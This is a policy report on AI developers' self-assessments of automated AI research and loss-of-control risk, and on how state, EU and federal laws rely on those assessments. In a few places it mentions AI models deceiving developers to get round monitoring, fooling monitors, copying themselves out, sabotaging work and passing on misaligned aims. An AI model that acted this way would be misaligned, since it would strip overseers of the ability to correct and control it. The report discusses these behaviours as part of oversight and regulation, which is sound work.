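# AI developers' own assessments of self-improvement and loss-of-control risk, and their use by regulators

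## What developers assess and why regulators depend on it

Companies that build the most capable AI models test those models for dangers themselves and publish some of the results. Two of these dangers are that AI systems will take over the work of building better AI systems and that people will lose the ability to direct, correct or stop a system. Regulators now use these assessments, largely because they can see little of a developer's work themselves.

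Two statements from September 2026 illustrate the kind of information officials receive. On the 17th Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from almost nothing in February. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026), "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Five days later Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reported in the accompanying *System Card* (2026) that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI.

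The official could read the first statement as a warning that AI has begun to build its own successors, and the second as an assurance that not much has changed yet. Anthropic made both statements within a week, and in each case it chose what to count, did the counting and wrote up the result. Whether the statements conflict depends on what each one measures, but knowing that isn't enough to decide whether either should change anything a government does.

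### The terms

The basic tool is the capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do when its testers try to get its best performance. A model that fails a programming task on one attempt may pass with clearer instructions, more attempts and better software tools, so a poor score can result from a weak model or from testers' lack of effort.

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, describes three common methods. The one that takes the fewest resources compares a new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe enough. In a bottleneck assessment, experts judge which missing skill prevents a novice from causing serious harm (laboratory technique, in the case of biological weapons), and the developer tests whether the model supplies it. In a threat simulation, people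 work through a long stretch of the dangerous task, some with the model and some without, and the developer measures the difference in their performance.

In September, Anthropic assessed Opus 5.5 partly by comparing it with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and judged its AI research abilities to be equal or slightly better. Any mistake in assessing the earlier model carries over to the new one. The Frontier Model Forum describes this method as usually sufficient for models behind the frontier, but Opus 5.5 was not really behind it. Anthropic also cited other evidence, including its internal measures of pace and some outside testing.

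Developers compare test scores with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which a developer's policy or a law calls for stronger safeguards. The developer's policy is called a safety framework, a published document that lists the severe risks the developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, because the model was not close to substituting for the company's research staff and had not caused a "dramatic" acceleration. Officials can act on a yes or no more easily than on a page of scores, but the answer then depends heavily on what the company means by "dramatic".

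A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. In a risk report, which is broader, the developer argues with evidence how much risk its models pose, including models that only its own staff use. Anthropic produced risk reports in February and August 2026.

Such internal use matters more for these two dangers than for most. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon has to wait until the company releases it. But a model that speeds up AI research does so from the day the developer's engineers start using it, and a model that might escape its operators' control could do so inside the company's network.

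Automated AI research is work by AI systems, under varying degrees of human direction, to build better AI. Recursive self-improvement occurs when AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. Companies disagree about where it begins. Some count any contribution by AI to the next model, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, and others count only a fully autonomous process. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the newspaper that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for a while, since engineers use one generation of models to write code for the next. An official therefore learns little from a company's statement that it is close to recursive self-improvement unless the company also says which definition it is using.

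### Pace and obedience

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The risk depends on whether a model does what its operators want, and whether they can step in when it doesn't. Self-improvement is a different kind of issue, concerning how fast capability grows and how much of the work people still do.

Either risk can arise without the other. If a perfectly obedient model did all of a company's research, change might still come too fast for safety teams or legislatures to follow. A model could also evade its operators' control at a company whose research had stalled.

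Pace and control also require different evidence. To assess pace, a developer can use work records, computing budgets, staff surveys and scores on research tasks. To assess control, it needs to know what a model does when it has a chance to misbehave, and it needs logs from whatever system monitors the model in use. Reassuring results on one don't apply to the other. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, tested Opus 5.5 before its release, it assessed the model's likely effect on AI research and stated that it had not tried to assess alignment, meaning whether a model's aims fit those of its operators.

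For alignment, outsiders mostly get a rating in words. In July, Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk of Opus 5 "very low". In September, it wrote that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "remains" low and pointed to its August risk report. An official comparing the two summaries would have to read the underlying report to learn whether the risk had risen or only the wording had changed.

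The risks of self-improvement and loss of control are connected. As AI systems do more of the research, people read less of the code and watch fewer of the experiments. Anthropic has warned that models which accelerate their own development could become harder to understand or control. A model with aims its developers dislike could also pass them on if it helps to train its successor. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, in which case faster research might bring faster progress on control too. But the Los Angeles Times reports that the company "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

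Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. The share was higher, about 12%, within the part that AI drove. These figures are weak evidence because they cover one week at one company, and the company decided what to call safety work.

### From voluntary testing to legal duty

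Developers began this testing mostly voluntarily. In May 2023 *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, a paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues at AI companies, universities and nonprofits, proposed that developers test models for dangerous capabilities and for a tendency to use them harmfully, and that the results inform decisions about training and release. That July seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September, and OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December. An executive order in October 2023 required developers of the very largest models to give the US government their safety test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

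Company safety frameworks became common with the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies pledged to publish one. They also pledged to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and to hold back a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. There was no penalty for breaking the pledge. By April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum had listed frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

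Legislators then built on the companies' existing voluntary commitments. The European Union's AI Act and a 2025 California law both require the largest developers to assess severe risks and document how they handle them. Developers still decide much of the content, including many of the tests and where to set thresholds. Under the California law in particular, the state can more easily penalise a developer for breaking its own framework than for writing a weak one. Officials who enforce these requirements still rely largely on the developers' own documents.

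### The information gap

Anyone can pay to use a released model and test it. However, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks, which show a lot about what AI systems can do, can't reveal how much those systems speed up AI development. That requires evidence from inside the companies, since only the developer has the unreleased model, the records of its training and the data on how staff use it.

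The most obvious gap in outsiders' knowledge concerns unreleased models. In spring 2026 Anthropic reported a staff survey that suggested a roughly fourfold gain in productivity from Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to offer to the public. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, complained in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that this was about the only direct public evidence on acceleration, and that there was virtually no public information about how Anthropic had conducted the survey. Redwood wanted to know, among other things, what question the staff had been asked. Outsiders also could not plausibly estimate the gain from the models they had, since Mythos Preview appeared to be much better.

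Training records are even harder to obtain. OpenAI tracks its models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text in material kept out of its training. Lower is better. In November 2026 it released some of its past figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On a logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models have scored below 0.8. If perplexity tracks general ability as well as OpenAI believes, a regulator would want to see it early, perhaps during training. OpenAI chose when to publish, after considering that the figures show competitors more clearly where it stands.

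Developers also hold the data on how AI is used inside their companies. Anthropic compiled its 26% from internal records, including messages on Slack, the office chat service. According to figures the company disclosed and Mint reported, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August, and its monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions. No outsider could have estimated either figure, or could tell from the block rate whether the agents behaved well or the monitor missed bad decisions.

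Developers give some outside evaluators access to their models. For its test of Opus 5.5, METR had ten business days of access through a programming interface and used five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, which METR then approved. METR later got much deeper access and could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the findings to mean that Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster, so a regulator with only the public version has METR's conclusions and a list of what is missing.

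The developer has far more data than the official, but it may not be much more certain about how to interpret it. According to METR, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure what to make of it.

### Two kinds of error, six kinds of decision

A developer's report can understate or overstate a risk. Either error may benefit the company, for reasons involving investors, rivals and regulation, but a company can also make either one in good faith.

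METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objects that the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. The company can truthfully say that AI cannot replace its researchers and still understate the risk if AI lets those researchers work twice as fast. The review also points to METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from staff surveys, which can overstate AI's effect. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had sped them up when the tools had slowed them down.

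A report can also become outdated. The February report covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so neither it nor METR's review applied to Mythos Preview.

How much an error costs depends on what the official does with the report. The possible decisions come to roughly six, though few officials have the power to take them all:

- allow a release, or continued internal use, which is also what happens if nobody acts;
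- delay it until the company has run more tests;
- restrict who may use the model, or for what;
- inspect, by sending staff or an appointed evaluator to look at the logs and the unreleased model;
- require safeguards, such as tighter security or closer monitoring of AI agents;
- write new rules for developers in general.

Understating a risk does most harm when a government is deciding whether to allow a model's release or its use in research, because the government can't easily undo a release once people have copied the model, and it can't undo research the model has already done. Overstating a risk probably does most harm in rule-making, since a statute may remain in force years after the model that prompted it is gone. Errors matter less when an official is deciding whether to inspect, because the purpose of an inspection is to find out, and a report the official only half believes may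 be reason enough to ask for one.

Some proposals would attach consequences to a developer's measurements in advance. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, suggests that policymakers specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that exceeded a threshold would have an incentive to move computing power and staff from those activities to AI applications or safety research. Policymakers would first have to choose a measure. Two candidates are the share of work that Claude leads and the multiple by which research has sped up, but in September 2026 these supported different conclusions.

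## What the law makes developers report and what regulators can do with it

California's law on frontier AI, which New York and Illinois have largely copied, requires the largest developers to set their own thresholds, publish them and act on them. The law itself sets no threshold for automated AI research. An official who wants to hold a company to its assessments has to read the statute alongside the company's safety framework, which contains most of the substance.

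### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to anyone who has trained or begun to train an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. This revenue test suits companies that sell access to their models. But a company with no high-revenue affiliate that trained a very large model, used it only for its own research and sold nothing would not have to give the state a framework or a report on internal use.

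The assessments concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore covers loss of control explicitly, but it doesn't mention automated AI research. A model's doubling the speed of its developer's research would count only insofar as it made one of those incidents more likely.

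A large developer has to produce four kinds of document:

- **Framework.** The developer publishes its approach to ten topics, including how it defines thresholds, when it uses outside assessors and how it manages risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". It reviews the framework every year and publishes any material change within 30 days, with a justification.
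- **Transparency report.** When the developer makes a new or substantially modified model available to others, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played. A system card will do.
- **Internal-use summary.** Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer picks, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.
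- **Incident report.** The developer has 15 days to tell the same office about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if lives are at imminent risk.

Loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. But if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, the developer has to report it even if nobody is harmed, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

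Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, they made risk assessments of internal models confidential instead of public, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also added an exemption to the rule on false statements, which matters a good deal to anyone who wants to rely on what developers say.

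The rule forbids a frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers may not mislead about their compliance with their frameworks either. Under the exemption, a statement made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances doesn't break the rule. (The clause on penalties names only large developers, so a smaller one can break the rule without facing a fine under this act.)

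The rule applies better to some of developers' typical claims than to others. A claim that AI leads 26% of a company's research may not be a statement about catastrophic risk. Rating a model's alignment risk "very low" surely is one, but a rating in words is hard to prove false, and the developer can answer that it believed the rating and had reasons for it. The rule works best in cases such as a developer claiming to have run a test that never took place.

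A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that if any statement about catastrophic risk might land a company in court, the safest course is to avoid the subject. That seems right for interviews and blog posts, which the law doesn't require, but less so for the summaries and transparency reports, which a large developer has to file anyway.

SB 53 also bars developers from retaliating against employees who report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the act, to the attorney general or federal authorities. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Others, such as an engineer on another team who notices that a summary is wrong, have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

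The Office of Emergency Services can do rather little with the internal-use summaries it receives. The act requires the office to review incident reports, but not the summaries. It also allows officials to pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but has no such provision for the summaries. It does not empower the office to delay a model, restrict its use or send inspectors. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to produce a required document or incident report, makes a false statement or breaks its own framework. For a company with just enough revenue to count as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales.

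### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same thresholds and much of the same wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The differences in the text are small, but several strengthen the official's position.

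The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final text, requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic. Developers must send internal-use summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. They need the office's agreement to report less often than every three months, whereas in California they only have to inform the state. The New York office may share the summaries with other government bodies. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or having good reason to believe it did. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

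New York also requires large developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the developer's owners and the people who will answer the office's questions, but not the developer's models.

The most useful difference may be the office's rulemaking power. According to Wiley Rein, its regulations could include additional reporting requirements. If the first summaries contain too little detail to be useful, New York's officials may be able to demand more without new legislation.

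Illinois became the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act takes effect at the start of 2027, but its duties on frameworks and audits begin only on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). According to BillTrack50's summary of the bill, developers will also have to send the state periodic summaries about internal use, and the act contains requirements on publishing audit results.

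Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The audit is fairly narrow, though. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* describes it as a check on whether the developer complies with its own safety framework, so an auditor could find full compliance with a framework that requires very little.

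Lawyers disagree about how uniform the three state laws are. Levi and colleagues call them an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine considers them similar enough to form a de facto national standard. The second description seems closer for the assessments themselves, because a developer can write one framework for all three states. The laws differ on deadlines, audits and which offices receive the reports.

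California's legislators have also considered two bills on who audits AI developers. As written in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enroll with a state agency. SB 813 would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and it has no revenue test. The developer must assess and reduce those risks. A Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out how, and a developer that doesn't sign it must demonstrate compliance another way.

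The Code addresses self-improvement more explicitly than any of the state laws. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, April 2026) compares the Code with the laws in California and New York and proposes a form of report that would satisfy all three. Delaney and colleagues point out that the Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk that developers must assess. The Code also requires protection against models that copy themselves out of the company or sabotage its work.

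Developers who sign the Code send the European AI Office a Model Report. It must include a detailed justification for accepting the remaining risk, a description of the security measures, and an account of how people have used the model, including to develop or oversee other models. This last item is close to what an official would want to know about self-improvement, and California's transparency report has no equivalent.

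Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request information from a developer, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. The duties on developers began in August 2025, and the power to fine them began a year later.

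### Washington

A federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), would rely much less on developers' summaries. The Department of Energy could obtain a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run its own evaluations, including for scheming and loss of control. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies a major gap in the bill. Its main sanction is a ban on deploying a model without complying, and it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. The ban would therefore not affect a developer that used its model only internally, although that developer would still have to cooperate on request.

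A federal statute could also override the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so state officials should first check any federal bill, including the FRONTIER bill that OpenAI backs, for a preemption clause.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, but a developer that misdescribes its safeguards to the public may still violate California's rule on false statements, which covers anything it says about managing catastrophic risk. The Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business practices, has also opened a probe of AI developers. The commission can compel documents that the state offices don't receive, but the probe doesn't provide regular reports.

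### Who writes the standard

| Regime | Applies to | Reporting on internal use | Who sets the standard | Main check on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Summary every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer picks | The developer, in its framework | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
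| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the state office accepts | The developer, "in detail"; the office can add reporting rules | Penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027; audits from 2028) | Frontier developers; many duties only above $500 million in revenue | Periodic summaries | The developer, in its framework | Annual independent audit against the framework |
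| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | General-purpose models above 10^25 operations | Framework, plus a Model Report for a model on the market | The developer, within the Code's list of risks and measures | Information requests, official evaluations, restrictions, and fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| AIREA (federal bill) | Developers of advanced AI systems | Code, data and weights on request | The Department of Energy, through its evaluations | Ban on deployment without compliance |

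In every regime discussed here except the federal bill, the developer largely writes the standard it must meet. Delaney and colleagues observe that California and New York require companies to describe how they reduce risk and to follow that plan, but set no minimum standard for the plan. The EU's Code specifies more of what a developer must assess and report, but also lets the developer define its risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable.

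California's law gives developers a reason to be vague. Suppose two companies have identical models and test results. One has promised to stop using a model internally if it completes 80% of a fixed set of research tasks unaided, while the other has promised "appropriate measures" in the event of "dramatic" acceleration. If both models score 85% and both companies carry on as before, California can penalise the first company but would struggle to show that the second has done anything wrong. New York's "in detail" requirement should help somewhat, but an Illinois auditor would have to check the second company against its own loose promise.

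The word "dramatic" comes from Anthropic's threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra believes the company has crossed that threshold. If it has, and it skipped a step that its framework requires at that point, California could treat the omission as a violation. But a court would first have to decide what "dramatic" means in a document that Anthropic wrote.

There is a serious argument for letting developers write the standard. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and eleven others, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) describes a dilemma in which legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. It relies on companies, which have much of the technical expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify the companies' claims.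 A threshold that legislators set in 2023 would probably look arbitrary by now.

But so far regulators trust developers' reports more than they verify them. Kwon and Casper find no independent verification mechanism in either the California or the New York law. The Carnegie report concludes that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and respond to the new problems that recursive self-improvement would bring. Expertise is also scarce enough that one of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.

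### Models that stay inside the company

Developers use their most capable models internally before anyone else can. Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it, and that Anthropic was using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing it. The internal version can also be riskier than the one customers get. Staff sometimes use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model change experimental code or launch training runs.

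Kwon and Casper trace the gaps in the law to its origins in product regulation, where a company takes on duties when it sells what it has developed. When a developer uses an AI system internally, there may be no sale to trigger those duties.

One result is that it is unclear which uses the laws cover. California and New York both require a framework to describe how the developer reviews its safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines that word. Its meaning could depend on how much employees use the model, how deeply they integrate it into other systems or how far they rely on its output. The ambiguity matters a little less than Kwon and Casper suggest, because the word appears only in the provision on reviewing safeguards. The periodic summary covers assessments of internal use, whether or not that use is extensive.

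It is also uncertain how far the EU's AI Act covers models that developers use only internally. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", but it applies to general-purpose models when a developer places them on the market. Kwon and Casper rely on a recital, a passage in the Act's preamble, that treats a model as on the market once its developer has built it into a system in service, which would bring most internal models under the Act. Yet Kwon and Casper also argue that regulators will mainly see a high-level framework for internal-only models, because the Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market. These two points don't fit together very well, because if the recital brings internal models within the Act, that is a good argument for requiring the Model Report too, and the AI Office would have reason to press it.

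Even when the law clearly covers a system, disclosures can lag behind changes to it. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a developer assesses in January. In February, the developer's staff fine-tune it daily, connect it to new tools and change how they work with it. By March the system may be much more capable, but if the developer has classed each change as minor, no new disclosure is due until the next quarterly summary. Under the EU's Code, updates depend on changes in capability as well as the calendar. This is better in principle, but the developer still judges whether a change has "materially undermined" its earlier safety argument.

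The hardest gap to close is the lack of outside information about internal models. A regulator that can demand documents has to know which company to ask and what to ask for, but with an internal model it may only learn these things by making the demand. New York's register solves half of this problem by identifying the companies. Incident reports and whistleblowers can reveal that something has gone wrong, but they provide little information about how the models are normally used.

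### What a good report contains

The laws let developers decide most of what goes into a report on internal use. An official who wants to judge a report, or ask for a better one, can use the guide by Delaney and colleagues. They want the developer to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that its use of a model is acceptably safe. The argument should address whether the model has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm.

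Their rule for when a new report is due has three steps. The developer first decides whether an internal system poses a higher risk than anything it has released, because the system is more capable, has fewer safeguards or comes from a new training method that makes misalignment harder to rule out. If it does, the developer checks whether its last safety case still holds. If the risk has grown in any respect that case relied on, the developer sends the regulator an update within 14 days. Otherwise it reports every three months, in case many small changes have added up.

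Under this requirement, if Mythos Preview's arrival inside Anthropic on February 24 had undermined the existing safety case, Anthropic would have owed an update by about March 10. Under a three-month schedule, a developer that had filed a summary just before February 24 would have owed nothing more until late May, weeks after the public announcement on April 7.

The guide sets several standards for the report itself, and an official can check some of them without much technical knowledge.

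The developer should give the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusion. METR, for instance, had to point out that the argument in Anthropic's February report did not account for substantial acceleration before full automation. A developer that raises such an objection itself has to answer it, and the official learns where the argument is weakest. Developers may pick objections they can easily answer, so an official can ask an outside expert for the best objection and check whether the developer included it.

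The developer should also explain what it has left out. If a report omits a sabotage test without explanation, the official can't tell whether the developer judged it unnecessary, forgot it, or ran it and disliked the result. In its assessment of GPT-5, METR said that some sabotage evaluations were unnecessary because the model's ability to act on its own was too limited. An official can challenge a reason like that, and can ask whether it still holds when the next model is more capable.

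A technical annex should give the full method of each evaluation, including the prompts, the scoring criteria and the scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks), so that outside experts can judge how hard the testers tried. For staff surveys, Delaney and colleagues likewise want developers to report how they worded the questions, defined a speedup and selected respondents, and how long respondents spent on each answer. Reporting this would have addressed most of Redwood Research's complaint about Anthropic's survey on Mythos Preview.

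In their guide, Delaney and colleagues write that a developer need only show that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI systems and other tools. That is reasonable for a single decision, but over several years it could let the standard slip, because every riskier public model raises the baseline for the next internal one. Officials should ask for the absolute level of risk as well as the comparison.

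In another proposal from April 2026, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, set out questions for developers under four headings: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Several of them ask for things an official could compare across companies:

- How long do models usually run without a human steering them: seconds, minutes, hours or days?
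- What proportion of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?
- Has the developer tried to get a model to fool its monitors consistently?
- Which internal uses does the developer prohibit?
- Roughly how many employees have access, and how senior are they?

The two proposals differ on which models to cover. Delaney and colleagues concentrate on systems riskier than anything the developer has released. Charnock and colleagues also include released models if the developer uses them for work such as AI research, safety evaluation or generating training data. Charnock and colleagues' rule looks better for self-improvement, because a model that speeds up its developer's research keeps doing so after release.

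Neither proposal is law. Developers already publish some of this material voluntarily, though unevenly. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex releases, and Anthropic's statement that staff used Mythos widely in the later stages of its development. Such statements confirm internal use but don't show how closely people supervise it. When California's legislators passed SB 53, they found that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently, and gave that as a reason to make reporting mandatory.

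### What to publish and what to tell only the regulator

In California, the public can see developers' frameworks and transparency reports. Only the state receives the internal-use summaries, incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, all of which are exempt from its public records law. New York similarly exempts summaries and incident reports. The public therefore learns least about internal use, where automated AI research takes place.

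One argument for secrecy is security. A description of who can access a model's weights, and how the company monitors those people, would help an employee who wanted to steal the weights. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers put this material in a separate confidential annex. For the same reason, they note, companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into their systems. They also warn that a misbehaving AI model might gain access to a published account of how its developer monitors it.

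Competition is another reason not to publish some information. Charnock and colleagues warn that figures on computing power could reveal a new training run long before the model's release. If a company disclosed a large shift of computing power towards internal use, its rivals might feel compelled to speed up their own automated research, so publishing evidence of the risk could increase it.

Developers may also fear embarrassment, since a company that admits to letting its models work for days with little supervision can expect criticism. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality can't entirely remove this concern, because the regulator may also dislike what it reads. But reporting is partly meant to make regulators concerned about unsafe practices, so fear of embarrassment is a poor reason to withhold information from them. It might justify keeping some information from the public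 if companies would otherwise water down their reports.

But anyone can check a company's later claims and conduct against what it has published. Publication may also help outsiders spot vulnerabilities or breaches that the company has missed, and lead developers to compete to look responsible. Only the experts whom the receiving office employs or consults can read a confidential summary. If SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for future policy, secrecy partly defeats that purpose. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized annual report on safety incidents, but the law requires no such report on internal-use assessments.

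Officials can resolve much of the conflict between disclosure and secrecy by applying different rules to different details. Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public high-level summaries and giving regulators or trusted third parties the sensitive details, with some information becoming public after a short delay. The case for secrecy is strong for access controls and the workings of monitoring systems, but much weaker for the wording of a staff survey, the share of training changes that a person reviews, or the reason for skipping a test. A thief or competitor would gain little from these last three.

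California and New York allow developers to redact trade secrets and material that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security from the documents they publish. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. Neither statute requires the developer to send that version automatically to the office that receives its other reports. An official who finds an important passage redacted can ask to see it, and should do so well before the five years are up.

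## Judging a claim about automated AI research

A developer's report on self-improvement usually concludes with a finding about whether its models have reached a threshold for automated AI research. To judge that finding, an official has to know what the threshold is and whether the evidence measures it. Often the evidence measures something related, such as how much code AI writes or how much faster employees feel they are working.

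### The thresholds at three companies

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would conclude that a model can do this if it is a superhuman AI research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

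Google DeepMind sets separate levels for accelerating AI research and automating it in the September 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework. The company reaches the acceleration level when its use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster, for instance twice as fast as in 2020–2024. A model reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team devoted to improving AI, at roughly the same cost.

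*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes Anthropic's threshold as also requiring a doubling, with the test being whether AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research during 2026, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes the updated version, so anyone comparing the company's February and August findings should first check whether they concern the same test.

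These levels are far apart. An AI assistant could be good enough to put OpenAI at High without much changing the company's overall pace, because researchers also spend time on work it can't do. A company working at twice its old pace would be at or near Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's threshold, but far below the fivefold pace that OpenAI gives as one sign of Critical.

Google DeepMind reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither of its capability levels for AI research, but that model is now a year old. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026, but it rates cybersecurity separately, so that rating is not a finding about automated research.

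On November 9, 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, in an amended prospectus for its share offering, it announced that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

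Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card assesses one model while the prospectus is about the company's future research. That seems right, but it makes the system card a poor source for the answer. A California official who relied on that card as the company's transparency report would have thought Anthropic was still below its threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls the threshold an early-warning threshold, so crossing it doesn't mean that a catastrophe is likely. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, in which case the warning came about four months late.

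### Tests of research skill

Delaney and colleagues want developers to report evidence of a model's ability to do AI research, both from tests and from measures of what it contributes to real work. Anthropic has published numbers of nearly every kind, so most of the examples below are Anthropic's.

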